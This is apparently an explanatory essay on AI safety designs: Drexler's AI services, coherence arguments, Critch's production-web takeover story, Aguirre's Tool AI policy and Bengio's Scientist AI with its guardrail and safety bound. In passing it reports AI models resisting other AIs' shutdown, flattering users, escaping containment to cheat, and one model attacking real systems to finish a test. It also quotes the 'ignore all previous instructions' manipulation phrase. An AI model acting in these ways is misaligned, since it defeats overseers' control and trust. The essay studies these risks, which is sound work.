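Militaries made the same kinds of mistake long before they had Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map. In 1988, the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew, which used little or no AI. In 2021, an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul, and the Pentagon admitted responsibility in less than a month.

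These cases show that the danger would remain without the software, but not whether the software increases or reduces it. That depends on both the number of strikes and the share that go wrong. Suppose a military without AI hits 300 targets in a day and 1% of them, or three, are wrong. If software halves the error rate but allows 900 strikes a day, four or five will be wrong. The same software would save lives if commanders used it to check 300 targets more carefully.

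Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to produce as many targets as possible. He thinks the time for reviewing each one is now so short that mistakes are certain. Lewis is more concerned about false assumptions that nobody challenges than about whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, such assumptions often led to civilian deaths, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat the error faster. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because without those checks a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

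## Proposals to build services and tools instead of a general agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could come to outdo people at everything and still consist of systems that each do one kind of job, as route planners and sepsis alerts do. He called this prospect comprehensive AI services. Each service would have a limited task and a limited time to finish it, and together the services could do whatever a general agent could.

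### Many systems with one job each

The collection becomes general because some of the services build new ones. Suppose a town wants software that finds leaks in its water pipes, and nothing suitable exists. Going by Drexler's list of development tasks, the work might run like this:

1. One service interprets the town's request and asks about anything unclear.
2. Another suggests designs, and a model trained on human opinions flags the ones people would object to.
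3. Other services build the leak finder and test it.
4. Once the town is using it, further services monitor it, collect complaints and prepare a better version.

The leak finder can't write software, and the services that built it don't run the waterworks.

In Drexler's account, AI speeds up AI research by automating more and more of the steps in ordinary development, whereas earlier writers on AI risk had often pictured a single agent that rewrites itself until it can do anything. The products he describes stay the same until their developers replace them, so the developers can test each version thoroughly before releasing it. Makers of self-driving cars already train centrally on the pooled experience of a whole fleet, instead of letting each car learn alone.

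Drexler concludes that a general agent would offer nothing compelling that services lack. This is partly true by definition, because he counts every useful ability as something a service could provide. But a set of services could still be slower or more expensive than one agent, and Gwern's argument about competitive pressure is a reason to think customers would care about the difference.

### A translator with no wider aims

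Drexler's main example of a safe service is translation. A translation program only takes in text and produces text, but translating very well requires knowledge of almost everything. Translating a chemistry textbook requires knowledge of chemistry, and translating a joke about a politician requires knowledge of politics and some understanding of people. Google trained one of the systems he describes to translate in both directions between 12 pairs of languages. Sentences with the same meaning had similar representations inside the network, whatever language they were in.

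Drexler argues that an AI translator could know enough psychology to predict how a minister will react to each possible wording of a treaty and still have no reason to influence the minister. Its training rewards translating well and using little computing power, so any effort spent on plotting would count against it. Because the task itself limits what the system does, developers don't have to keep it ignorant.

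This depends on how they measure a good translation. If they compare the program's output with existing human translations, its effect on readers is not part of the score. If a company instead keeps whichever version leads customers to buy the most, it is selecting for influence, as YouTube did when it began to reward the later effects of its recommendations. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks resemble translation. Running a business does not seem to be one of them, because a business succeeds through its effects on the world, and he warns that broad understanding of people could create enormous risks in a company run by AI for unlimited profit.

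The market has also moved away from specialised services. People now translate with the same general language models that write programs and operate computers. Drexler was right that broad knowledge would help with translation, but a model that can do all these things doesn't have the limits of a system built for only one of them.

Short tasks can also add up to a long project. Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, imagines one service that spends an hour making a long-term plan, and another that spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for the step after that. A chain of these hour-long services could run a company for ten years. The program linking them would be a scaffold, and the whole system would be an agent.

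### Why consistency doesn't require goals

Drexler's translator would be very intelligent without pursuing anything in the wider world. Some people thought mathematics ruled this out for a sufficiently intelligent system. Their reasoning starts with someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and who will pay a penny for each swap they like. This person pays to swap an apple for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple, and ends up with the fruit they started with and three pence less. An intelligent system would presumably avoid such losses by making its preferences consistent.

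John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices between gambles satisfy a few conditions, we can describe it as maximising expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. If an apple has a utility of 3 and a cherry 1, an even chance of either has an expected utility of 2. An agent that maximises something sounds like an agent with a goal, and a powerful agent with a slightly wrong goal could be catastrophic.

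Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows where this goes wrong. Take any system at all, and let *h* be everything that has happened so far. Then define the utility of an action *a* as

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

Utility can be attached to whole histories of behaviour instead of to results. If a utility function gives a score of 1 for every step at which a robot twitches, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser of expected utility. The fruit trader also becomes consistent if we suppose that they enjoy trading in a circle and think it worth three pence.

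Every possible system can be described as maximizing some utility function, so this description doesn't distinguish systems that have goals from those that don't. Errors in a utility function also aren't always dangerous. If the function wrongly assigns the highest utility to one history in which Shah stubs a toe, the worst result is a minor injury. A mistake about something broad, such as whether people care if their experiences are real, could be far worse, but that concern already assumes a system that pursues broad goals.

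Shah adds that a system could predict the world very well, know how to change it, and still choose its actions without using that knowledge. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about people's choices. His argument therefore shows only that intelligence doesn't logically require goals, not how many intelligent systems will have them.

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes an earlier step in the reasoning. It argues that the theorems people cite don't show that an agent must maximise expected utility or lose out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, assumes its conditions and doesn't show that an agent loses anything by breaking them.

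Other replies accept Shah's logic but look for what it omits. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) calls the argument technically sound, but suggests that behaviour is goal-directed when a goal describes it more briefly than a list of actions would. For example, "it wants to win" is shorter than a list of a chess program's moves, while the twitching robot's utility function just repeats the list of twitches.

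Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on coherence and goals, argues that AI systems can still be pushed towards goals, because a system with conflicting aims wastes effort and so has a reason to reconcile them and pursue the result more consistently. This would not affect the robot, which has no aims to reconcile. Yudkowsky objects that developers grade AI systems on results, and that such training would remove a habit of trading in circles because the habit wastes resources.

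Grace adds a system that already has aims, and Yudkowsky adds a training method that rewards outcomes, neither of which is in the theorem. Yudkowsky's addition is realistic, since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily. It makes the dispute about how people train AI, which is what Shah thought it should be about.

### Economic pressure and Wei Dai's objections

Shah himself expected superintelligent systems to be goal-directed by default, because people have goals and want machines that achieve them. A system that searches for whatever achieves its goal can also find methods nobody has thought of, as AlphaGo did with its 37th move in a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Shah later considered goal-directed systems even more likely, because reinforcement learning seemed more likely to lead to AGI than he had thought.

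Shah still wanted researchers to look for designs that would be just as useful without pursuing one goal over the long term. The candidates included Drexler's services and a system that follows instructions with enough common sense not to stop people from giving it new ones. Shah thought nobody knew enough to rule out such designs, though he didn't claim to know how to build them.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, answered that such designs looked about as unpromising as goal-directed ones. Researchers have theory about agents with goals, and might one day use it to prove that a particular agent is safe. They would have to start almost from nothing for the alternatives. Shah replied that there probably wasn't time for proofs, and that an adequate informal solution would very likely be enough. Dai pointed out that theory also helps people think clearly when they aren't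 proving anything, and Shah agreed that this was the biggest drawback of his approach.

Dai also argued that goal-directed agents get economic efficiency "for free". Designers of anything else have to make it both safe and efficient, and competition may push them back towards something much like an agent. Shah replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and he hoped to convince everyone involved of this. Persuasion would work best if the people who profit from an agent also suffered the harm from a disaster. Most of the harm would fall on others, so a company could fully understand the danger and still find the agent worth building. Shah conceded that the point was a strong one.

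The last disagreement was about the risk of keeping a human in charge, as most alternatives do. Humans can be manipulated, fail to cooperate or come to want worse things. Shah objected that an agent's goals must also come from humans. Dai suggested giving the agent the goal of doing what humans would want if they had thought for longer and avoided corruption. Real people could decide to defer to the same ideal, but something might corrupt them first. Shah accepted that a goal-directed AI might solve this problem and that it was unclear whether any other kind could.

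The school in Minab shows how much can be lost when a design relies on people to catch errors. But Dai's remedy requires someone to specify idealised humans correctly, and any mistake in that specification would be built into an agent that real humans no longer control.

### Harm that no system seeks

Services that are each safe on their own can still cause harm together, as route planners already do when they crowd streets. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described how this could happen on a much larger scale.

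Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that continue regardless of which agents perform the steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Persuading the whole group not to go can even be easier than persuading one member.

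His main story, the "production web", goes as follows:

1. Researchers publish a method that combines language and planning. Technology companies use it to sell assistants that recommend more profitable business decisions.
2. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind.
3. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and other industries trade mostly with each other, because they respond fastest. Together they can make almost anything without outside help.
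4. One company develops an assistant for engineers, which also improves the assistant for managers. Within a few years, software and robots replace most of the remaining staff, who receive generous retirement packages.
5. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers are being harmed.
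6. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies and can't stop them.
7. The companies use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch then varies who does what in the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves instead of being left behind, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose influence. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards faster production. If one company refused to automate, another would take its place.

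These companies have goals, which Critch describes as roughly to maximise production, although the real objectives are hidden in networks that developers trained on successful business practices. Human extinction is a side effect. Because the companies have goals, the story doesn't show whether goal-free systems could have the same result. But competition could also select among services without goals, as population-based training did with simple learners.

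One reply to Critch is that a company whose AI faithfully serves its owners could automate just as fully and compete just as well. The company would not use up the oxygen, because its owners don't want to suffocate. If every company had such an AI, the story would stop around step six. On this view, the underlying problem is still misaligned AI.

However, AI systems that serve each owner faithfully may not protect what the owners share. Suppose 100 companies have one owner each, and each company could earn an extra £2 million by switching to a dirtier process that does £5 million of damage, spread evenly over the 100 owners. An owner whose company switches gains £2 million and bears only £50,000 of the damage, so every AI recommends switching. Once all 100 companies have switched, each owner has gained £2 million and lost £5 million. The owners would all be better off with a ban, and good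 AI advice could help them agree on one. Governments have limited pollution in this way, though often late.

Much depends on whether people can coordinate in time. Another reader of Critch's post thought the slow versions of the story require an implausible failure to coordinate, because people would have years to notice the problem. Critch recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing humans aside and making competition less intense. He doesn't say how much competition would be tolerable, and mentions that companies have sometimes competed to raise safety standards.

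Drexler recognised that linked services might begin to behave like an agent, and called for more research on how to prevent this. He was more confident that deliberate collusion could be prevented, because a single honest critic can expose a deception if developers use many different systems with different knowledge and have some of them check the others' answers.

That protection requires the systems to be really different. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when many agents are alike, one unusual case can make them all fail at once. They then reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, which looks like agreement to the people monitoring them. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on three model families, so a critic could easily make the same mistakes as the system it checks.

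### Tool AI as a public policy

Drexler thought developers would have good commercial reasons to choose services. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to require something similar. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* identifies three properties that are dangerous in combination: autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (the range of things a system can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). Its chapter *Engineering the future* sorts systems by how many of these properties they have.

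| High levels of | Example | What Aguirre recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | A program that bids in auctions | Build it |
| Generality only | A small language model | Build it |
| Intelligence only | AlphaGo | Build it |
| Two of the three | A powerful general oracle that only answers questions | Build it, with major efforts to manage the risks |
| All three | AGI or superintelligence | Don't build it until people can guarantee its safety |

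Aguirre accepts that the permitted systems could still cause harm. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrolled AGI to a pet tiger. Tools could help someone make chemical weapons, flood public debate with fake people, put many employees out of work and keep users hooked on personalised content. His answer to whether society can manage these risks is "a clear...maybe". He proposes strict limits on publishing powerful models, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.

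Keep The Future Human proposes four measures to prevent AI systems from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Governments would track the computing power that companies use for AI and cap how much any one system may use. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm. Riskier systems would have to meet tougher safety standards.

Within these limits, people would have to keep making the important decisions. Any system that acted by itself would need a guarantee, by which Aguirre means a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. For a widely used system the probability would have to be tiny, because the risk builds up with every use. The reason could be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Such proofs are practical for short programs, and he hopes AI will extend them to much larger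 ones. Researchers exploring this approach include Yoshua Bengio, who has also proposed Scientist AI.

He argues for waiting because people can still build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, but may be unable to undo a disaster. He admits that waiting would delay some medical cures. He also rejects the claim that a country must build AGI before its rivals do. If nobody can control the result, he argues, the race determines only which country superintelligence takes over first. This should persuade a government that expects to lose control, but one that expects to keep it would conclude that it must build AGI first.

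### Drawing the line and holding it

Aguirre's three properties are matters of degree, so regulators would have to decide how much of each is too much. Computing power is an attractive measure because regulators can count it. It helps predict a model's capability, but it is a very poor guide to autonomy. A developer can turn a permitted oracle into an agent by adding a scaffold, without further training. A cap on training would not cover this, so the liability rules and safety standards would have to.

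Aguirre recommends combining several AI components and ordinary software into larger systems that are general and highly capable. He expects these systems to remain controllable because people can monitor how the parts work together. But the same parts would form an agent if someone removed the points where a person must approve the next step. Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview with Aguirre, covers this tension between autonomy and control.

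In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Claude Mythos 5 did roughly the opposite when it kept attacking real systems to complete a test.

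The code would permit much more than Aguirre's policy, since a model could be autonomous, general and highly intelligent as long as it deferred to people. Compliance would also be harder to check, because nobody can read a neural network to confirm that it ranks human control first, whereas an inspector can see whether a product has a button for approving each action. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

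Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also argued for a control outside the model. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that he thinks an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. That would help even if training had failed to give the model the right priorities, as long as someone noticed the problem in time.

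Drexler, too, wrote in 2019 that "there is no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He thought someone would probably build a general agent unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that powerful AI services would exist by then and could keep such an agent under control.

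## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no stake in outcomes

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for 2018, is trying to build Scientist AI, a system that could keep dangerous AI agents under control, as Drexler hoped. Its core is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Scientist AI without any equations and suggested using it to speed up research, check what AI agents are about to do, and help people build smarter AI safely. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues then tried to show mathematically, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026),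 that training such a system is very unlikely to produce a dangerous one. Their paper is the most developed argument so far that a lack of goals can make an AI system safer.

### Goals that nobody specified

Bengio and colleagues use the term *implicit agency* for goal-directed behaviour that a system's designers never specified and may not be able to detect. They think both main stages of training a chatbot encourage it.

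In the first stage, the model learns to imitate human writing. People write while pursuing their own aims, such as staying alive, and a model that learns to write like them may pick up those aims. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio mentions experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to keep other AI systems from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain as a way of earning rewards, because it isn't clear how saving another AI would help. Imitation might explain it, since people often protect others like themselves.

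In the second stage, developers reward the model for answers that people rate highly. This selects answers for their effect on the reader, as in the example of the patient and the disease, and can produce a chatbot that flatters its users. Bengio and colleagues fear that more capable systems will deceive people or resist being shut down.

The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, was surprised that Bengio worried so much about imitation when companies openly train agents to pursue goals. Bengio worries about both. If rewards cause most of the trouble, developers could avoid it by stopping after the imitation stage, and would have less need for a new way of learning from text. The behaviour of today's leading models doesn't show which stage causes more of the trouble, because they have been through both.

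In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio writes that agents have recently escaped containment to cheat on tasks and have coordinated towards goals nobody specified. The four break-ins Anthropic disclosed don't fit this description, because as far as Anthropic could tell, the models were pursuing only their assigned tasks.

### Recording who said what

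Building a Scientist AI starts with rewriting its training data, a process Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation. A program labels each record as either a fact or a communication act. Facts include direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs. Almost everything else is labelled a communication act, meaning something that a particular person or organisation said at a particular time. For example, the data might truthfully record that the Flat Earth Society made the false claim in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards.

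LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* suggests that this would also weaken the common trick of manipulating chatbots by writing "ignore all previous instructions". The Predictor would treat those words as a fact about what someone wrote, not as an order.

The Predictor then learns to explain the records. If the head of a bank tells a newspaper that the bank is sound, a model that imitates people might repeat the claim. The Predictor has to explain why the banker made it. Its designers require the possible explanations to include that the claim is true, and another is that the banker wants to prevent a run.

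Here is how the estimate might work, with invented numbers. If 90% of such banks are sound, and bankers call their bank sound 99% of the time when it is and 90% of the time when it isn't, the probability that this bank is sound is

0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.908

The banker's claim hardly changes the estimate, because almost any banker would have made it. If the bank has also been paying customers late, as 1% of sound banks and 40% of unsound ones do, the probability that it is sound falls to about 20%.

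A probability updated on evidence in this way is called a Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues write the Predictor's target as

*P*ₙ(·) = *P*₀(· | *D*ₙ)

where *P*₀ stands for the probabilities before seeing any data, which favour simpler explanations, and *D*ₙ is the set of *n* records. Nobody can calculate this exactly for every possible statement, so training pushes the network towards it. The loss, a measure of how far the network's answers are from the target, is zero only if they all match.

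A second component, the Explainer, generates hypotheses that might be relevant to a question. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over them to reach its answer. The system can also show users the hypotheses it relied on.

Bengio and colleagues call this kind of answer honest because it depends only on the data and the starting probabilities, not on the answer's effects, though it can still be wrong.

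Few of the verified facts concern psychology or politics, so the Predictor has to learn what it means for a statement to be true from mathematics, programs and scientific measurements, and then apply this to claims about people. Wiblin could imagine this working well or "completely falling apart". Bengio expects a failure to show up as uncertainty, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. But the network might learn that a political claim counts as true when most experts repeat it, and then be confidently wrong. Bengio and colleagues think training would discourage this, because a false interpretation would fit badly with the rest of the data, but they treat this as an assumption that experiments should test.

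### Training that ignores what happens next

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may have a reason to influence events. In LawZero's example, a footballer on Brazil's team predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then plays badly on purpose.

Consequence-invariant training removes this incentive by never rewarding a model for what happens after people use its outputs. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of past records, and its developers use only those records to choose between versions of it. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but training doesn't favour answers for their effects.

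Developers may add later events to the data when they train a new version. The newspaper's engineers did something similar with bank failures, and their forecasts climbed to 94%. Scientist AI has some protection against this feedback, because it treats each published forecast as a possible cause of what happened next and could learn that the forecasts were causing the banks to fail. However, the mathematical argument covers only one training run on one dataset.

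Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Roughly, they swap future events that the starting probabilities treat as equivalent, and require training to treat a predictor and its swapped version alike.

One example is a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If the system publishes a chance of a rise between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance. Up and down are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give the same chance of a rise at −3 as of a fall at 3. It can't steer the number towards 10 from every starting point, because that would mean pushing upwards at both −3 and 3. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the definition rules out only some kinds of steering. Bengio and colleagues add that it would be difficult to check whether a system meets the definition from its answers alone.

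### Withholding dangerous answers

A scaffold between the Predictor and its users runs a check called the guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely some specified harm would be if it released the answer and if it didn't. If the difference is too large, it withholds the answer.

In LawZero's example, someone asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns only "noprediction".

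The guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without the answer, where odds are the chance that harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chance of harm would be 1% without the answer, releasing it multiplies the odds by about 42, from about 0.01 to 0.43. The natural logarithm of 42 is about 3.7, and the scaffold withholds the answer if this figure reaches a threshold people have chosen.

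A scaffold that withholds answers because of their expected consequences is goal-directed. Bengio accepts this and calls the guardrail "a kind of agentic thing". The advantage is that people can inspect its goal, which is written in ordinary code, although they can't inspect the probabilities in the same way because those come from a neural network.

The comparison also assumes that giving no answer is safe, which would be wrong in a hospital that relied on the system to warn of sepsis. Answers that are harmless separately might also be dangerous together, for example if someone asked about each step of making the toxin in a separate question. Bengio and colleagues say that developers would have to check for such combined effects before using the system.

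### The chance that training goes wrong

Training begins with a randomly initialised network and involves further random choices, so the same method can produce different predictors. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous one. They call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed limit compared with a system that never answers. Their main result is

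P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

To define the two terms, they sort possible predictors into narrow bands by loss, so that predictors in the same band are about equally far from the ideal answers overall.

- *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random.
- *C*_bad is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in any band.

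Suppose that no more than one in a billion random networks in any band is dangerous, and that training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common. Then the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most

1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000,000

The overall chance is an average of the chances in each band. Each of those is at most one in a million, so the overall chance is too, whichever bands training favours. But if training could make dangerous predictors a billion times more common, the limit would be 1 and therefore uninformative.

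Nobody has measured *C*_bad or *R*_shell, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be calculated directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would show *R*_shell is large, but finding none wouldn't prove it is small. How useful the result is therefore depends on their reasons for expecting both numbers to be small.

They expect a small *R*_shell because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. For example, the Predictor might serve as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 damaging replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

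Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause. If 1% of predictors failed to recognise emotional dependence, and this flaw alone led to all 10,000 mistakes, the share of dangerous predictors would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful mistakes barely affected the loss. They consider this unlikely, because the mistakes would conflict with other things the Predictor had learned.

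They expect *C*_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training does not select for predictors that cause harm. Dangerous predictors could become more common only by accident, for example if training selected for some other property they had.

In the interview, Bengio describes the result as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network couldn't do. This sounds more reassuring than it should, because a typical random network is harmless only because it is incompetent. The right comparison for a well-trained predictor is with random networks that happen to predict equally well. Such networks are so rare that researchers could never collect a sample to measure directly how many are dangerous.

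The argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the data or the starting probabilities, and that a perfect Bayesian predictor would be safe enough behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that *C*_bad is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal answers, so if those are safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor eventually will be too. But this argument doesn't establish how much computing power is enough.

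### Harms outside the argument

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It concerns only the risk that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude several other dangers, all of which can arise from systems without goals:

| What the argument excludes | How a goal-free system could cause this kind of harm |
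|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | A route planner helps a burglar escape |
| Honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power | Targeting software relies on an old record and suggests bombing a school |
| Hazards that the data don't reveal | A model designs a fusion generator without a warning, because the inventors who noticed the danger published nothing |
| Agents built on the Predictor | A short script turns a question-answering model into an agent that pursues paperclips |
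| Several predictors interacting | Route planners send too many drivers down the same streets |

The guardrail could still prevent some of these harms. It would routinely check whether releasing the fusion generator design might lead to a disaster, even if the user never thought to ask. Wentworth feared that a text predictor would answer such a question with whatever people usually write. The Predictor should do better because it estimates whether a statement is true. But it could miss the danger if its data contained no evidence of it.

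The guardrail is less helpful against people who control the system, since they can remove it. Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to establish a dictatorship is probably more likely than humans losing control of AI. He wants governments to agree on how to share that power.

### Hidden goals and unreported knowledge

Training might produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that searches through plans using its own objective. Consequence-invariant training wouldn't reward this, but it doesn't rule it out. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound covers dangerous predictors whatever makes them dangerous. A mesa-optimizer would still have to give many coordinated wrong answers to get past the guardrail, and they expect such predictors to be rare. Whether this answers the objection depends on *C*_bad and *R*_shell, which nobody can measure.

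Another concern is that a network's answers might leave out something it has learned. AI researchers call the task of drawing out this information *eliciting latent knowledge*. A chatbot answers as a person might, which may differ from what the network has inferred. The Predictor's hypotheses are written in ordinary language, so people can ask directly how likely each one is. Training also penalises explanations that contradict each other.

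Bengio and colleagues call this a partial solution. The network might contain beliefs it can't express in words, and its explanations could look sensible while something else determined its answers. Bengio says people would at least get honest answers to questions asked in ordinary language. That depends on whether the Predictor has learned the intended meaning of "true", even on subjects where the data contain almost no verified facts.

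### Predictions that make themselves true

Bengio illustrates self-fulfilling predictions with an AI that people trust so much that they vote for whichever candidate it predicts will win. Its prediction would decide the election, even if training had never rewarded it for influencing voters.

In Scientist AI, the scaffold makes this choice, not the Predictor. It checks what would happen if it published a particular forecast, and looks for forecasts that would still be correct after publication. If there are several, it chooses between them using rules that people can inspect. In the bank example, a rule to choose the least harmful forecast would select 5.9%. If no forecast would be exactly right, the scaffold can publish one that comes close.

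This works well for a bank, since almost everyone would rather it survived, but the scaffold can't use it to decide which candidate should win an election. The 2025 proposal suggested withholding forecasts that would improperly influence elections, or predicting what would happen if the AI had no influence. The second idea resembles the counterfactual oracle and shares its drawback, that the forecast may be wrong once people read it.

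### Whether success would bring back the same dangers

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system would be dangerous if it worked. If someone asked it how to cure cancer, for example, its answer might include instructions for building an AI agent to do it. Anyone who followed those instructions would face the usual dangers of agents.

Scientist AI's guardrail is a partial defence, because it would estimate the risk of releasing that answer. The Predictor also rates statements instead of choosing plans. But a scaffold could ask it to rate thousands of plans for curing cancer and then keep the best one, and people would still have to check a plan they might not understand.

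A reader of the 2025 proposal argued that a program that rates chess moves, though it looks like a mere classifier, becomes a player as soon as someone makes the moves it rates highest. Another reader replied that an agent, unlike an oracle, adjusts its outputs to how people will respond. Kenton and colleagues' test for goals draws a similar distinction. The reply is a good defence of the Predictor, but the chess program and its user together are still a player.

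The two readers also disagreed about how easily people could avoid building agents by accident. The defender of Scientist AI described a range of training methods, from training a system over several years to raise a company's share price, which almost certainly produces an agent, to judging a system only by its answers, which is much less likely to. A third reader pointed out that a system trained in the safer way might need more computing power to become equally useful, which could bring back some of the danger. Experiments would have to show which effect is larger.

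*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also expresses doubt that a system can understand causes without acting on the world. Observations may show that two things occur together but not which causes the other. Scientist AI would be at a disadvantage against systems that can run experiments, and companies would probably prefer those systems.

However, the Predictor can learn from experiments that people have already done, including records of what happened when people or AI agents took particular actions. Bengio adds that it could estimate which new experiment would be most informative. Scientists could then run that experiment and add the results to the data. This would answer the objection about causes, but waiting for people to run every experiment might be slow, which is the problem Gwern raised about tools in general.

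### Arriving too late

Wiblin also reports the objection that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because AI is improving so quickly and costs so much to develop. In the interview, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors and hoped to get hundreds of millions from governments. He thought a full-sized version would cost billions.

Bengio replies that most of the existing technology can be reused. Scientist AI can use the same kind of neural network as a chatbot and learn from the same raw text, so only the preparation of the data and the training objective need to change. LawZero also plans to produce useful systems along the way, such as an early guardrail for existing agents, which might reduce the risk enough to give researchers more time.

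Wiblin also raised the argument for improving current methods instead. If the chance of disaster is 50% and fairly simple fixes can reduce it to 10%, those fixes remove four times as much risk as a perfect solution that eliminates the last 10%. Bengio doesn't think people have to choose between the two approaches, and considers even a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable. That is a good reason to fund LawZero as well as other work, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI will be ready in time.

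### Experiments so far

LawZero has not yet demonstrated that Scientist AI works. The 2026 paper lists what contextualisation has to achieve but doesn't provide a finished program for it. The experiment described on LawZero's *Research* page concerns a different question, whether existing language models notice when researchers disturb their internal calculations. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell which sentence the researchers had disturbed, often without a mistake. Since developers sometimes use one of these disturbances in training, models might be able to detect from it that they are being trained.

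Bengio has described two experiments that would test Scientist AI more directly. In one, researchers would train a small model, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare its honesty and ability with those of an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they would further train a larger existing model with the new data and objective. This would be cheaper than training a large model from scratch, but the mathematical argument wouldn't apply, because the model might already have acquired goals from its earlier training.

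Comparing abilities may be difficult. LawZero has found that most of the openly available models it tried do worse on standard tests after even a little extra training of any kind. Bengio suspects their developers fitted them too closely to those tests. A drop in Scientist AI's scores might therefore not mean it had become less capable.

The AI chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026 for training and testing parts of the system, according to LawZero (2026). In November, Be Giant described the system as still under construction.

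### Building an agent on the Predictor

Bengio also wants to use the Predictor to build an agent, because companies want to buy agents. A program would propose actions and use the Predictor to estimate how likely each one was to achieve the user's goal without causing harm. It would then carry out one of the best. Bengio says that similar mathematics can show that this agent is safe, but the 2026 paper does not cover agents.

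An agent searching for effective actions may also find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000. It will almost certainly block any single harmful action, but if the agent searches through 5,000 of them, the guardrail will approve about five, and one of those may look like the best way to reach the goal.

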